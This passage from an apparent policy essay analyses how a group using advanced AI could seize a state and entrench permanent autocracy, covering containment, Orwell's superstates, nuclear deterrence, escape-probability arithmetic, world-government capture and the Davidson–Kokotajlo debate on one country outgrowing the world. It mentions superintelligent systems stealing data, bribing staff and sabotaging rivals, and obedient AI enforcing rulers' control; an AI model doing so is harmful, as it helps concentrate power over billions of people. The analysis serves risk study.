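These arrangements fall well short of MAIM. They give the two governments a way to discuss accidents, which could reduce the risk of either mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but they don't define what kind of AI project either side would consider intolerable. Both governments continue to compete openly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer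 China-US relations* (2026) recorded objections from two Chinese ministries.

Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thought that the United States was ahead in AI but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He considered this an obstacle to cooperation, but it helps containment, since a rival too far behind to catch up could do little to contain a captured state.

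Middle powers have begun to coordinate too. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. The signatories included leaders from democracies, such as Germany, Canada and Australia, and from non-democracies, such as Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

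The statement is not binding. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes it as "just a call to action", though possibly a promising sign that these countries are learning to work together. They could give it more force by closing their combined markets to AI companies that refuse safety tests and audits, an idea from Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This might influence a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would matter much less to rulers who have already chosen to give up foreign revenue.

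Canada and the European Union went further in October, announcing an alliance that covers defence, critical minerals and AI. They plan to cooperate on AI models, computing capacity and cloud services under their own control, as reported in News' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future* (2026). Canada will also join the body that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG*. This looks more like balancing than the September statement does, because it could make both partners less dependent on American technology. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice.

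### When the captured state is the protector

The hardest case for the containment view is a captured United States, because many of the countries with the strongest reasons to resist it depend on it for their defence. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on American nuclear protection. Their armed forces use American aircraft, satellites and intelligence, and some of these countries host American troops. Even Britain, which has its own nuclear warheads, carries them on missiles from a pool it shares with the United States.

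The new rulers could threaten to withdraw all this and leave the allies exposed to Russia or China. The allies could build up their own forces, but that would take years. They could turn to China for help, which would mean relying on another autocracy. Or they could cooperate with the new rulers and hope to keep some independence. Walt thought that weak states were most likely to give in to a threatening power when they had no useful allies, and many American allies might soon be in roughly that position.

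The main countries left to contain the United States would then be China and Russia. They might well do so, since balance-of-power theory requires only that their rulers want to keep their own power. But those rulers would have no particular reason to restore American democracy. They might support an opposition movement to weaken the regime, or might prefer to divide the world with it and let each great power dominate its neighbours. Nobody would control the world, but some 340 million Americans would live under an autocracy, and many people in allied countries might too.

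A captured China would face a better group of rivals, provided the United States and its allies remained democracies. Containment would then protect many free countries, where people could publish what the regime wanted to hide. Containment might still do little for people inside China. When Hungarians rose against Soviet control in 1956, the United States had been containing the Soviet Union for about a decade, but it did not send troops to help them.

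## The view that autocracy could become permanent without world conquest

An autocracy could last forever without ruling the world if it kept control of its own people and nobody else could defeat it. Several such regimes might exist side by side, each too strong for the others to conquer, and their subjects would be no freer than people under a single world ruler.

George Orwell described the possibility of permanent autocracy without world conquest in his essay *You and the Atom Bomb*. The weekly *Tribune* published it in October 1945, about ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima.

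### Orwell's unconquerable states

Orwell thought that ordinary people have a chance against their rulers when the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, and that expensive weapons favour despotism. He credited muskets with making the American and French revolutions possible, and rifles with letting small nations fight for their independence. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured large industrial states. By his count, five countries could fight a major war in 1939 and only three in 1945. Building an atomic bomb took an enormous industrial effort, so he expected the bomb to concentrate power further.

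Orwell thought the countries with the bomb would probably agree tacitly never to use it on one another, and would threaten only people who could not retaliate. These countries would be "unable to conquer one another", and their subjects would be unable to revolt. Only slow changes in population might upset the balance. He wondered what sort of society would develop in a state that nobody could conquer and that was in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbours.

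George Orwell's novel *1984* (1949) imagines autocracy becoming permanent without world conquest. Three superstates (Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia) rule most of the world and fight constantly over the land between them. The hero reads in a forbidden book why none of them can win. Each is so large and well defended that the other two could not conquer it even together. In the novel's 1950s, hundreds of atomic bombs fell on industrial cities, and the ruling groups realised that a few more would end organised society and their own power with it, so they stopped dropping the bombs, though they still build them.

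The endless war helps all three governments at home. It uses up goods that might make people comfortable and educated enough to question their rulers, and the fear of an enemy makes dictatorship seem necessary. In this way the superstates "prop one another up, like three sheaves of corn". A permanent peace would have much the same effect if each state were still safe from invasion. In the past, rulers who believed their own lies risked losing a war, but rulers whom nobody can invade can believe almost anything. Orwell had this idea before the atomic bomb existed. In a wartime letter, quoted on the website of the Portuguese institute Mais Liberdade, he feared that in a world of unconquerable superstates two and two could become five if the ruler wished it.

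The forbidden book also lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall: foreign conquest, a revolt of the masses, the rise of a discontented middle group, and the rulers' loss of confidence. None of Orwell's three superstates can now be conquered, and revolt is unlikely because people have nothing to compare their lives with. This is why the Party forbids citizens to learn foreign languages and keeps them away from foreigners. The remaining dangers come from within the elite. The book doesn't list the ruler's death, since Big Brother is a face on posters and will presumably never die.

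The system depends on all three superstates stagnating together. Science has nearly stopped in each of them, and if one began to innovate again, it might build the decisive weapon that all three are supposedly looking for. A world of several permanent autocracies would face the same problem if AI kept improving quickly, because one might pull far enough ahead to conquer the rest.

Orwell did not believe that such regimes would last in reality. In *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), he criticised Burnham, the American political theorist whose forecast of three great empires had influenced his own. He wrote that an everlasting slave empire would either never come about or not endure, and that the Soviet regime would have to become democratic or perish. One of his reasons was that dictators make enormous mistakes when public opinion cannot restrain them, as Hitler did when he attacked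 the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting. This argument is much weaker in the novel, where no mistake can lead to conquest.

The decades after 1945 went better than Orwell had feared. The United States, Britain and France all acquired nuclear weapons and remained democracies, which counts against his rule about expensive weapons. Algerians and Vietnamese won independence with mostly cheap, simple weapons, even though the United States had the bomb throughout its war in Vietnam. In 1947 Orwell hoped for a group of democratic socialist countries in Europe but thought the obstacles overwhelming. About fifty years after the Treaty of Rome, the political website openDemocracy ran an article arguing that much of what he hoped for had happened. Christopher Snowdon (2024), in *You do not exist*, also thinks Orwell was too pessimistic about the future of liberalism.

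### Nuclear weapons as protection for autocrats

The containment view relies partly on nuclear weapons to deter a captured state from conquering the world. If deterrence works, it will also stop other countries from overthrowing the new rulers, because a government that can answer an invasion by destroying several foreign cities is very hard to remove from outside, whether or not its own people want it.

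North Korea is the clearest current example of an autocracy that nuclear weapons help protect from invasion. In the autumn of 1950, American and allied troops overran most of the country before China intervened and drove them back. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and now has perhaps fifty warheads. Another such invasion could kill millions of people in Seoul and Tokyo. Two dictators without nuclear weapons were overthrown. An American-led coalition removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, and Muammar Gaddafi, who gave up his weapons programme that year, fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. North Korean state media have cited what happened to both men as a reason to keep nuclear weapons.

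But the Kim family held power for more than half a century after the Korean War before testing a nuclear weapon. During that time the regime had an alliance with China and thousands of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. It also survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, and neither a foreign army nor a popular revolt came close to removing it. Nuclear weapons probably made an already well-protected regime safer, but they cannot explain why North Koreans have been unable to overthrow it.

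Foreign governments might try to remove a regime before it gets nuclear weapons. Orwell considered a similar case in *Toward European Unity* (1947), when the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not. He thought an American attack was the least likely of the futures he imagined, because a country with any trace of democracy left does not easily start a preventive war. In 1994 the American government considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site but negotiated instead. If a group captured a country that already had a large arsenal, such as the United States, foreign governments would not have this opportunity.

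Nuclear weapons prevent foreign conquest, but they don't stop a ruler from dying or a party from losing faith in itself. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in the 1980s, and nobody invaded it, yet the Communist Party lost power in 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) criticizes Orwell's essay for never asking what would happen if a superstate collapsed. Regimes can also become milder without falling. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), noted that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that the Chinese could return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death.

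They also don't stop foreigners from broadcasting news, sheltering exiles or refusing to trade. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea, and smugglers have carried South Korean television programmes into the North. The government punishes people who distribute these programmes severely, presumably because it fears, as Orwell's rulers did, that its subjects might compare their lives with those of their neighbours.

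In his article on stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare considers entrenchment in one great power perhaps the likeliest long-term danger from totalitarianism, mainly because authoritarian government is already common. Conquest, by contrast, has become rare. Clare counts almost no open attempts to seize very large territories in nearly fifty years, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine limits the comfort he takes from this. Entrenchment at home also avoids the hardest step, defeating everyone else.

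A permanent autocracy that never conquered the world would control only part of the future, but possibly a large part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group captures a country with a fifth of the world's people and has a one-in-ten chance of keeping it forever. Its expected share of humanity's future is 2%. A group with a one-in-a-hundred chance of ruling the whole world forever would have an expected share of only 1%.

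### A trap that countries fall into one by one

A more general argument, made in forum discussions of long-term risk, is that if free countries sometimes become autocracies and can never become free again, all of them will eventually be autocracies. A small chance of becoming one would only make this take longer.

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument clearer. All the chances here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a free country has a 1% chance of falling in each century and can never escape. The probability that it is still free after 100 centuries is

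0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. After 500 centuries the probability is below 1%.

Now suppose that a fallen country has a 10% chance of escape in each century. It will stay free for 100 centuries at a time on average, then spend an average of 10 centuries under autocracy before it gets out. Over the long run the share of time it spends under autocracy is

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. If there is no escape, halving the chance of falling only delays the end. Even a modest chance of escape means that the country is free most of the time.

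Having many countries also greatly delays the point at which all of them have fallen to autocracy, but doesn't prevent it if escape is impossible. Suppose ten independent countries each have a 1% chance of falling each century and no chance of escape. After 100 centuries, each has a 63% chance of having fallen, and the chance that all ten have fallen is 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1%. After 500 centuries, the chance that all ten have fallen is about 94%.

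History suggests that autocracies have been far easier to leave than this. Clare reports V-Dem's finding that every country was autocratic before 1849, mainly because so few people could vote, and that 91 countries are democracies today. But the argument requires only that some autocracies be permanent. If one in ten falls into autocracy led to a permanent regime and countries always escaped from the others, a country's chance of entering permanent autocracy would be 0.1% per century. Its chance of avoiding this for 1,000 centuries would then be about 37%. The escapes since 1849 show that most past autocracies were not permanent, but they are weaker evidence about a kind of regime that has never existed.

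A contributor to the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* doubts that such a regime would make sense even for its own rulers, since someone who holds absolute power for thousands of years might have little reason to go on oppressing people. The contributor would like to see a proper analysis using game theory. The request is fair because the arithmetic is based on an assumption of permanence, with no explanation of why every later generation of rulers would want to continue.

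The outcome may be very different if people can escape autocracy only while some other country is free to help them. Imagine a world of ten countries, all of which have fallen to autocracy. If each had a 10% chance per century of freeing itself without help, there would be a 65% chance of at least one escaping in the next century. But if escape requires help from a free country, all ten stay under autocracy forever.

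If the ten countries fell independently of one another, they would hardly ever all be captured at the same time. While one was captured, the other nine would usually be free, and the captured country would probably escape long before the others fell. The average wait for all ten to be captured at once would be tens of billions of centuries, far longer than the age of the universe. With only two countries, it would be about 680 centuries.

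The first of these figures is not reassuring, because real countries do not fall independently. During the 1920s and 1930s, democracies collapsed across much of Europe within a few years of one another. If there were even a 0.1% chance per century of an event that captured all ten countries at once, the average wait would fall to about 1,000 centuries, and nearly all the danger would come from such events. Examples might include a technology that made every autocrat secure, or the conquest of the world by one state.

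Help from outside might also weaken gradually, with each new autocracy making the others slightly harder to leave. Suppose there are many countries, and a captured country's chance of escape per century is 10% multiplied by the share of countries that are free. About a tenth of countries would then be autocracies in the long run, little different from before. But if new methods of control cut that 10% to less than the 1% chance per century that a free country falls, countries would fall faster than they escaped, and eventually none would be free.

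### The capture of a world government

A world government would expose every country to a single takeover, because a group that captured it would control them all without invading any of them.

Caplan warned in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that exaggerated fears of disaster would persuade people to accept a world government, which might later become totalitarian. He also quoted the passage on Econlib. He wrote that people who want countries to unite against such disasters should consider the possibility that "unification itself is the greater threat". He thought the history of totalitarian movements showed the value of moderation and even of doing nothing, because many supposedly intolerable problems turned out to be better than the cure. He also admitted that he had never lost a night's sleep over this risk.

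Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports free trade and mostly open borders, makes a longer case against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute. One of his main objections is that people could not escape a bad world government by moving to another country, as millions have escaped bad national governments. A totalitarian world government would also face no foreign armies, and there would be no freer society abroad whose example might encourage its subjects to demand change.

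Somin and Orwell both see a tyranny as being in more danger when its subjects can compare it with something better. They seem to disagree about rivals because they consider different kinds. Somin has in mind rivals that are at least fairly free and whose successes people can see. Orwell's superstates help to keep one another in power, but all of them are tyrannies that prevent their people from learning about the others.

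Somin accepts that a world government would probably begin as some kind of democracy. He worries about what might happen to it over decades or centuries, especially in a crisis. Most of its citizens would have little or no experience of democratic government, and he compares the world's average level of political development with Germany's in 1933 or Russia's in 1917. A federal constitution might limit its powers, but he points out that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time.

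He illustrates the danger with a world democracy that has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. The same calculation as before shows that 37% is the probability that it would remain a democracy, and that the risk of dictatorship would be 63%. His assumption therefore supports a stronger warning than he gives. However, a constant 1% per year is only a guess, and a well-designed government might do much better.

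People who favour stronger global institutions reply that leaving countries to act separately is also dangerous. The sociologist James Hughes made this point in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), a talk to people who study catastrophic risks. He thought many of them had a libertarian bias, and told them that besides the risks of government "there are also risks of anarchy". Clare worries about capture but accepts that global dangers may require strong enforcement powers.

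Somin thinks agreements among a few major powers would usually be enough. The 1987 Montreal Protocol greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization has lowered trade barriers with only modest limits on its members' sovereignty. Craig Lerner, in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2017), also calls global governance a "problematic solution" to existential threats.

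Somin's approach suits problems that a few large countries cause, because those countries can make most of the difference even if the rest do nothing. It is less convincing for dangers that a single small country could create, such as an engineered pandemic, because an agreement that covers 95% of the world's laboratories might still fail. Somin's strongest reply is that a world government would itself be dangerous, and that people who urge precaution about pandemics should be just as cautious about tyranny.

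How much a group would gain by capturing the common institution depends on how much power the institution has. A group that captured a world government with its own army and police would gain enormous power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has no troops and can only report violations to its members and the United Nations Security Council, so a group that captured it would gain very little. The AI institution suggested in the joint statement that Norway and Finland launched resembles the agency much more than a world government. But an agency without force has little power over a government that refuses to cooperate. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and kept its weapons programme.

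## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how a country might come to dominate the world through economic growth. A country that grew until it produced over 99% of the world's output might have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop a leader from pulling ahead. He calls the argument speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

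### Growth that keeps speeding up

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, so each doubling takes about as long as the one before. Davidson puts the doubling time at roughly 30 years. If all countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes don't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it will still be eight times as large after both have doubled.

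Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Advanced AI might cause such growth by removing a limit on every existing economy. A country can spend its income on more machines, but it can't buy more workers in the same way, because people take about twenty years to grow up. If robots and AI systems could do all the work that people do, a country could use its output to add more labour, which would produce more output.

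Machines that build machines would make growth fast, but that alone would not make it accelerate. If a robot workforce needs a year to build a second one of the same size, output keeps doubling once a year. Growth accelerates if the machines also improve the technology, so that the next doubling takes nine months and the one after six. Davidson thinks that with the best possible technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double in weeks.

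Most economists do not expect anything like this, as Davidson acknowledges. An essay on the economics blog ChatGDP puts mainstream estimates of AI's effect on annual growth at tenths of a percentage point. Forecasters who expect modest effects usually assume that regulation and other obstacles will prevent many tasks from being automated, and that those tasks will limit growth in the rest of the economy. The blog's own model assumes that machines can do office work and nearly all physical work. Even then, it predicts that a fully automated economy would grow by 18% a year, doubling about every four years. The blog's argument and Davidson's would both mostly fail if robots turned out to be poor at physical work.

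### Two closed economies

To illustrate superexponential growth, Davidson uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here *Y(t)* is a country's output after *t* years, *Y0* is its output at the start, and *k* is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate is *k* times its current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate.

Suppose the world has two economies, with outputs of 60 and 40, that neither trade nor learn from each other. If *k* is 0.0005, the larger initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%.

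| Years from start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 17 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy has about 86% of all output when it has grown 10-fold, and about 98% when it has grown 100-fold. A few months later its output becomes infinite in the equation, and the smaller economy has still not tripled. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation can apply only for a limited period, before growth runs into physical limits.

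The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. At first, the ratio of their sizes is only 60 to 40. By the end, the larger economy is growing so quickly that the same lag produces a ratio of 50 to 1. ChatGDP compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on a descent because each reaches the slope a little after the rider in front.

Davidson uses this to estimate how fast growth would have to become. A country that is 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3%. If output eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large as its rival. With the 18% growth in the blog's model, the same 14-year lead would make the leader about ten times as large, and the rival would still have about 9% of their combined output.

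In the example, neither economy adopts the other's improvements. Suppose instead that the smaller one immediately copies every improvement the larger one makes, and grows at the same rate. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller reaches 400, and when the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller reaches 4,000. Their shares stay at 60 and 40 percent however fast they both grow.

### Trade, and the need for more than half

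Real countries trade, and a group of countries that trade freely can grow like one large economy. The United States produces a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trade while the other countries traded freely with one another, they would grow like a single economy three times its size. Under the same equation, US output would have grown by only half by the time theirs became infinite.

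A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or together with its trading partners, before it can outgrow everyone else. Once it has that much, it can do without trade, which strengthens its position in negotiations because it can refuse any deal that would let the others keep up. A country with a quarter of world output lacks this leverage. Davidson doubts that such a country could reach a majority through bargaining, and the United States has not reached one through trade in the past hundred years.

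To judge whether AI could take one country past half of world output, Davidson uses Britain as a precedent. Its share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's combined. If that ratio increased eightfold, the United States would have a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

Britain's rise is a weak precedent. It took four centuries and ended at about a twelfth of world output, so it shows that a technological leader can gain on other countries but not that it can overtake all of them combined. Other countries copied British machinery throughout the nineteenth century, and the American economy was already larger than Britain's well before 1900.

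An alliance could pass half of world output more easily than a single country could. Davidson lists the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to just over 50%, so any one of them could end the majority by leaving, though South Korea and other friendly countries might make up the loss. A captured United States might well lose several of these partners, and would then have to reach half by itself.

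### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs, but measuring output as a single number obscures this. A leading country that cut itself off from foreign chip companies would have to recreate much of their knowledge, including how ASML makes its lithography machines.

Davidson accepts that a leader would lose a lot of output by ending trade but thinks it might do so anyway. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's production to a third. The leader still has 60% and goes on to outgrow the rest. It could also end trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell. If economies were doubling every year, a country that lost two thirds of its output would need about nineteen months to recover. With even faster growth, the delay might be a few weeks.

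This reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader lost two thirds and the others lost only half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20. The quick recovery also depends on growth already being extremely fast and staying so after the break, but a shortage of chips might slow the research and robot-building that growth depends on. Gradual separation avoids most of these problems, but it gives other countries more time to notice and prepare.

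### The precedent for later splits

Davidson also considers whether a group that outgrew the rest would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 100 people each controlled an equal share of the world economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on, so people who foresaw this might prefer not to start.

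They might go ahead anyway, as coup plotters do despite the risk of being overthrown later. They might also use AI to make binding promises not to split again. Davidson finds two other answers more convincing. A common ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could unite the group against outsiders without giving any part of it a reason to turn on the rest. And if the group is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. The rulers of a captured state would be well placed to do this, so the precedent is a bigger problem for an alliance than for them.

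### Copying the leader

For Davidson, the most convincing objection is technological diffusion, the spread of technology from its inventor to others. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed.

AI has also spread quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped competitors, because it included a graph of how performance rose as the model used more computing power on a problem. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can pay to use. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from getting hold of a few chips, phones or robots and taking them apart.

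Diffusion might even increase after human-level AI arrives. The leading country would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. AI companies could make a lot of money by combining AI labour with these foreign resources. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German factories to build new kinds of robots. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. If only one American company could offer this service, it might keep much of the profit, but competition between several would leave more of it to the Germans.

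Each company would gain from such a deal, while the whole country would bear the loss of its lead. To prevent diffusion, the government would therefore have to forbid a huge number of profitable sales. This would make the country poorer in the short run and increase only its *share* of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would do this to other democracies. Its companies compete with one another, many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly countries to dominate them, and a ban could push foreign customers toward Chinese AI companies.

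A coup could remove these obstacles, because rulers who wanted to dominate other countries could forbid the sales without the public's agreement. They could also have obedient AI systems run the government and much of the economy, which would give them far more detailed control than any past government had. An ordinary dictator who bans technology exports relies on customs officers who take bribes and managers who look for loopholes. With AI systems in those jobs, the rulers could examine every sale and refuse any from which foreigners could learn too much.

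Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated attempt to block diffusion. He thinks an alliance led by the United States might make a similar attempt against authoritarian countries without a coup. A coup would make such an attempt more likely, but it would not move foreign factories into the leading country's territory.

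### Could a lead of a few months be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a written exchange with Davidson that Davidson had overestimated diffusion, because ideas leak at an ordinary human pace. If one country's progress sped up a hundredfold, foreign engineers would still take months or years to take apart a new product, work out how it was made and produce their own version, which would be obsolete by then.

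Kokotajlo also expects secrets to become easier to keep once AI systems do the research. No human would need to know them, and a foreign government can't place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. He thinks stopping these systems from leaking would be much easier than silencing an industry full of people. A country further into an intelligence explosion would probably also be harder to hack. He concludes that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a lead of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

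Davidson asked why copying would not speed up as well. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, so if AI can invent a hundred times faster, it should be able to copy at least that much faster. Davidson was assuming that both sides had similar AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader had superintelligence. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could be almost as fast as invention if other countries had equally good systems.

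Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might give the leader about a million times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as its followers. He likened this to having perhaps a thousand times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. He accepted that Germany, using Chinese AI that was six months behind, might then copy American products too slowly to catch up.

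He did not accept that the leader would therefore win. Software progress must eventually slow, and the followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If the leader's factories and robots still needed years to multiply, the followers would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial expansions to overlap, so that after six months the leader might already have more than half of the productive capacity that mattered for further growth.

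Whether a six-month lead is enough for one country to match all the others depends on how fast its machines and factories double. Suppose the country starts with a quarter of the world's machines and factories, and everyone else's stay the same. It has to triple its own to match theirs, which takes about 1.6 doublings. If its machines and factories double every year, this takes 19 months, so a six-month lead is far too short. If they double every three months, it takes less than five months, and a six-month lead is enough.

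A company would need to grow much more than a country to overtake the rest of the world. In an appendix to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. He estimated a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later found the scenario more plausible, because by the end of an intelligence explosion the company would have much better AI to design its robots.

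They also disagreed about companies such as ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and work with the leader's nearest rival instead. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent systems could steal its data, bribe its staff or buy directly from its suppliers. Davidson expected theft to fail, since ASML already keeps important information offline and in people's heads, and thought rebuilding its factories would still take many months. But he conceded that ASML would have no rival to wait for if the leader could sabotage them all for years, and thought this might be Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

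### How far behind the followers are now

Several organisations measure how long AI capabilities take to spread. They often compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two kinds is also a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

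In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

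The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The open Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. The comparable gap for open models released in the first nine months of 2025 was six to ten months.

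AISI cautioned that its results apply only to hacking and don't predict whether open models will repeat the large improvements of two closed models from April 2026. The next Chinese model it tested, Kimi K3, had not repeated them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

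Other tests suggest a longer delay. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap seemed to be only two months. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests, so tests they have not seen are probably more reliable. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

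Whether the present gap of several months would be harmless or decisive depends on how fast growth becomes. In an economy that doubles every 30 years, four months of growth adds less than 1% to output. If output doubled every year, four months would add about 26%, and if it doubled every month, the leader's output would be sixteen times the follower's.

*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the gap may be widening because American companies use AI to develop their next models.

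None of these measurements shows how quickly others could copy a leader that was trying to keep secrets. American companies now sell access to most of their best models, and their researchers publish some of their findings and move between employers. Rulers who wanted to outgrow the world would keep the best systems to themselves, so outsiders could not test them or use them to train their own models. Companies already hold some models back, which is one reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. The tests also compare only software, and a country that copied a model within months might still take years to build the robots and factories the model had designed.

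### What export controls have achieved

American restrictions on advanced chips are the closest thing so far to an attempt to block diffusion. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits. It has since both tightened and loosened its policy. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

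Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that this supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. The Commerce Department's November rule was meant to end the practice. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre that would give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

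Smugglers have also moved chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China.

These leaks show how hard it is to control a valuable product that many companies want to sell. They are much weaker evidence about what a determined government could do, because the American government was licensing large sales to the same country. Chip controls also don't stop ideas from spreading. They limit how many AI systems a rival can run, but a rival that learns how to train better models can get more out of the chips it has.

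### Energy from space

Even if the leading country stopped others from copying its technology for a while, it might not stay ahead. Technology probably has limits, and a country that reached them would stop pulling away. The others would eventually catch up, and each country's output would then depend on its resources rather than on when it made its discoveries.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson calculates that a civilisation that could capture all of the sun's energy might increase its output a billionfold, if it did not run out of raw materials. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead, and it claims 90% of the solar system's energy and materials while it is ahead. When other countries later match its technology, it still has 90% of the resources, and they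 have no comparable supply left to claim.

In this example the country's share stops falling but does not increase. Space could help a country *become* dominant only if the first to arrive could take a share of it much larger than its share of world output, for instance if a country with 60% of output could seize over 90% of the solar system. Davidson thinks this is plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries might anticipate the seizure and insist on a share of space, or the leading country might persuade them that it would respect their independence on Earth.

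The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but the rulers of a captured state might ignore it. Davidson suggested in the exchange with Kokotajlo that other countries could use their earnings to buy advanced AI and spacecraft and go to space themselves. Kokotajlo doubted that the leading country would sell them anything good enough to compete with its own.

Before it could claim most of the solar system, the leading country would have to stay ahead long enough to build a large industry in space. How long it could stay ahead depends mainly on how quickly other countries, with worse AI, could copy its technology while it tried to stop them. Davidson is more uncertain about this than about any other part of his argument. No existing measurement settles the question, because no country with a large lead in AI has yet tried to keep the technology entirely to itself.

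## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect rival states

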